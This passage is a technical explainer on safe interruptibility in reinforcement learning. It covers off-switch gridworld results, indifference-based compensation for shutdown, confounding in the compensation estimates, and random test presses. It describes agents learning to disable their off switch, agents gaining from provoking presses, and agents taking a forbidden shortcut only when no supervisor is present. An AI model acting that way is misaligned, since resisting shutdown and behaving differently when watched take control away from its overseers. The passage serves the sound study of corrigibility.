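The recorded reward $r_2$ averages at most 0.5 when interruptions happen half the time, and no value in this task exceeds 2, so the target averages at most 1.75. The safe action is still valued at 1.8 or more, so looking just one step further than the one-step target is enough to teach a Q-learner to avoid the interruption. Cutting the return when an interruption begins restores the one-step target at that point.

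The theorem has conditions that a shutdown button may not meet. The agent has to keep trying every action in every state, so it must sometimes carry on after a press, with a probability that shrinks towards zero as it learns. Otherwise it might never learn what happens beyond a state where operators always stop it. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true of a robot that stays off for good.

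### The off-switch gridworld and later tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two deep-learning agents on a small map whose short route to the goal crosses an interruption tile. On half of visits, the tile holds the agent in place until the episode ends, with a reward of −1 per step. A longer route passes a button that disables the tile. A2C, an actor-critic method trained on five-step returns, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a version of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

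Rainbow's result depended on two details of its training. When the tile overrode the agent's move, the update had to credit the move that was actually made, not the one the agent had proposed. The researchers also disabled Rainbow's usual n-step returns, to avoid what they call "partial on-policy behavior". Their example is another map, where drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes most later moves random. A one-step Q-learning agent drinks it, because it values the next state as if it would act well from there. With three-step returns, the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. That is better behaviour on this map, but n-step returns would also teach an agent to avoid its off switch.

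The gridworld researchers explained the results by whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction doesn't predict the behaviour. Safe Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions. What matters is which actions the target assumes:

| What the method learns from | Response to interruptions |
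|---|---|
| Best next action (Q-learning) | Ignores them |
| Next action drawn from the agent's own policy (Safe Sarsa) | Ignores them |
| Next action actually carried out (ordinary Sarsa) | Avoids states where they happen |
| Total observed reward (evolution strategies) | Avoids such states, and also picks actions that don't trigger them |

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds that the version of Sarsa in the third row tries to disable the off switch. Uncorrected full returns belong in the last row, so they give an agent the most ways to learn from button presses. Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. Langlois and Everitt point out that learners that ignore them won't detect or avoid damage to themselves.

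In *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, Möhn tested both algorithms with λ = 0.9 on a pole-balancing task, ending the episode whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. The cart's average position shifted from −0.06 to −0.12 with Sarsa and from −0.07 to −0.16 with Q-learning. One would expect long returns to cause a shift with Q-learning, but this one is weak evidence. Möhn considered the results inconclusive, and the theorem covers only overridden actions, not ended episodes. Hudson used a recent variant of the off-switch gridworld and found that agents unable to refuse shutdown usually pushed the button. None of these experiments compensated the agents.

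*AI Safety Gridworlds* also mentions a remedy from *Enter the Matrix* (2017) that continues the interrupted episode in a simulation. For the robot's payment, simulated rewards would replace the missing part of a full return, so the estimate would depend on the simulator instead of the critic.

### When people press because things are going badly

Operators usually have a reason to press the button, and that reason may also affect the rewards. Suppose one afternoon in five is icy. The robot earns 0.4 per route step on icy afternoons and 1.15 on clear ones, which still averages 1. Operators press at the start of the route on 8% of icy afternoons and 0.5% of clear ones, or 2% overall. The average returns in the pause version are as follows.

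| Afternoons | Not pressed | Pressed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Clear | 11.5 | 9.35 | 2.15 |
| All episodes in the log | 10.1 | 3.95 | 6.1 |

A pause lowers the robot's return by about 2 on any afternoon, but comparing all pressed episodes with all unpressed ones gives an estimate of 6.1. Four fifths of the presses happened on ice, so the comparison mixes the effect of the press with the effect of the weather, a problem called confounding. More episodes wouldn't correct this. Compensating the robot with a reward of 6.1 would give it a strong reason to provoke a press.

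The formula for the payment can contain this mistake. Carey and Everitt write utility indifference as an algorithm in which $H = 1$ means that the human lets the agent continue and $H = 0$ that the human asks it to shut down. Their compensation is

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H = 0],$$

where $R^N$ and $R^S$ are the normal and shutdown rewards. These are conditional expectations, so each one averages over the situations in which people made that choice. For the robot they are 10.1 and 3.95. Their second algorithm, causal indifference, instead uses $\text{do}(H = 1)$ and $\text{do}(H = 0)$, which mean that something outside the situation sets the human's choice. The corresponding averages are 10 and 8. Nearly all the error is in the shutdown term, because a rare event can select a very unusual set of afternoons. (Causal indifference builds these expectations into the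 agent's objective and doesn't pay compensation.)

Also conditioning on the state solves the problem if the state includes the ice. The critic then learns a gap of 1.4 for icy afternoons and 2.15 for clear ones, though only four of its twenty presses come from clear afternoons. Armstrong and O'Rourke's version conditions on the agent's whole history, which controls for everything the agent has observed. But operators may see things the robot doesn't. Designers could record what the operators saw and give it to the critic, even if the robot's policy never receives it.

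If the state omits the ice, the estimated gap depends on the estimator. Full returns give a gap of 6.1. A one-step critic trained to convergence on the log uses the same estimate for the nine remaining steps in both branches, so the weather's effect on those steps cancels and the gap is about 2.0. That is correct for a press at a random time but slightly too high for the presses people actually make, where the true gap averages 1.55.

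Under permanent shutdown the branches never rejoin, and both estimators give a gap of about 11.1, but the true gap averages 6.5 at the moments when people press. The robot would therefore receive 4.6 too much on average, so it would gain from anything that made operators quicker to press on ice.

### Test presses

Designers can avoid confounding by pressing the button at random times. Random presses would fall on icy and clear afternoons in their true proportions, and the average pressed return in the pause version would be 8 instead of 3.95. Each test lowers the robot's return by the gap, about 2 for a pause and 11 for a permanent shutdown. Twenty permanent shutdowns would reduce total reward by 220, compared with the roughly 10,000 the robot earns in its 1,000 continuing episodes.

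Test presses also address the rarity of presses in the data. If the designers use full returns and can choose how many of 1,020 episodes contain a press, the estimated gap is most accurate when the numbers of episodes with and without a press are proportional to the standard deviations of their returns. For permanent shutdown, this means pressing in about 100 episodes, which barely changes the standard error, from 0.25 to 0.22. For the pause, it means pressing in nearly half, which reduces the standard error from 1.37 to 0.39. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning in general, choosing the data-collection policy so that return estimates have provably lower variance. A one-step critic needs far fewer test pauses, since twenty are enough for a standard error of 0.17 if the critic has settled and the two branches share their later states.

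Random presses measure the gap between the shutdown and continuation values at random times, but the robot receives its compensating reward when people choose to press the button. If the critic can't see what prompts a real press, the designers can get the right average gap only by experimenting on real presses, with the robot obeying some and ignoring others at random, and comparing the results. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem requires the robot to ignore some presses, and those would supply this data. Outside a simulator, this experiment is dangerous because the robot would ignore presses that somebody thought necessary.

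The robot must also be unable to tell a test press from a real one. In another *AI Safety Gridworlds* environment, a supervisor is present in half the episodes and punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, and both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. A robot that recognised test presses could likewise behave differently after them, and the shutdown value estimated from the tests would then not apply to real presses.
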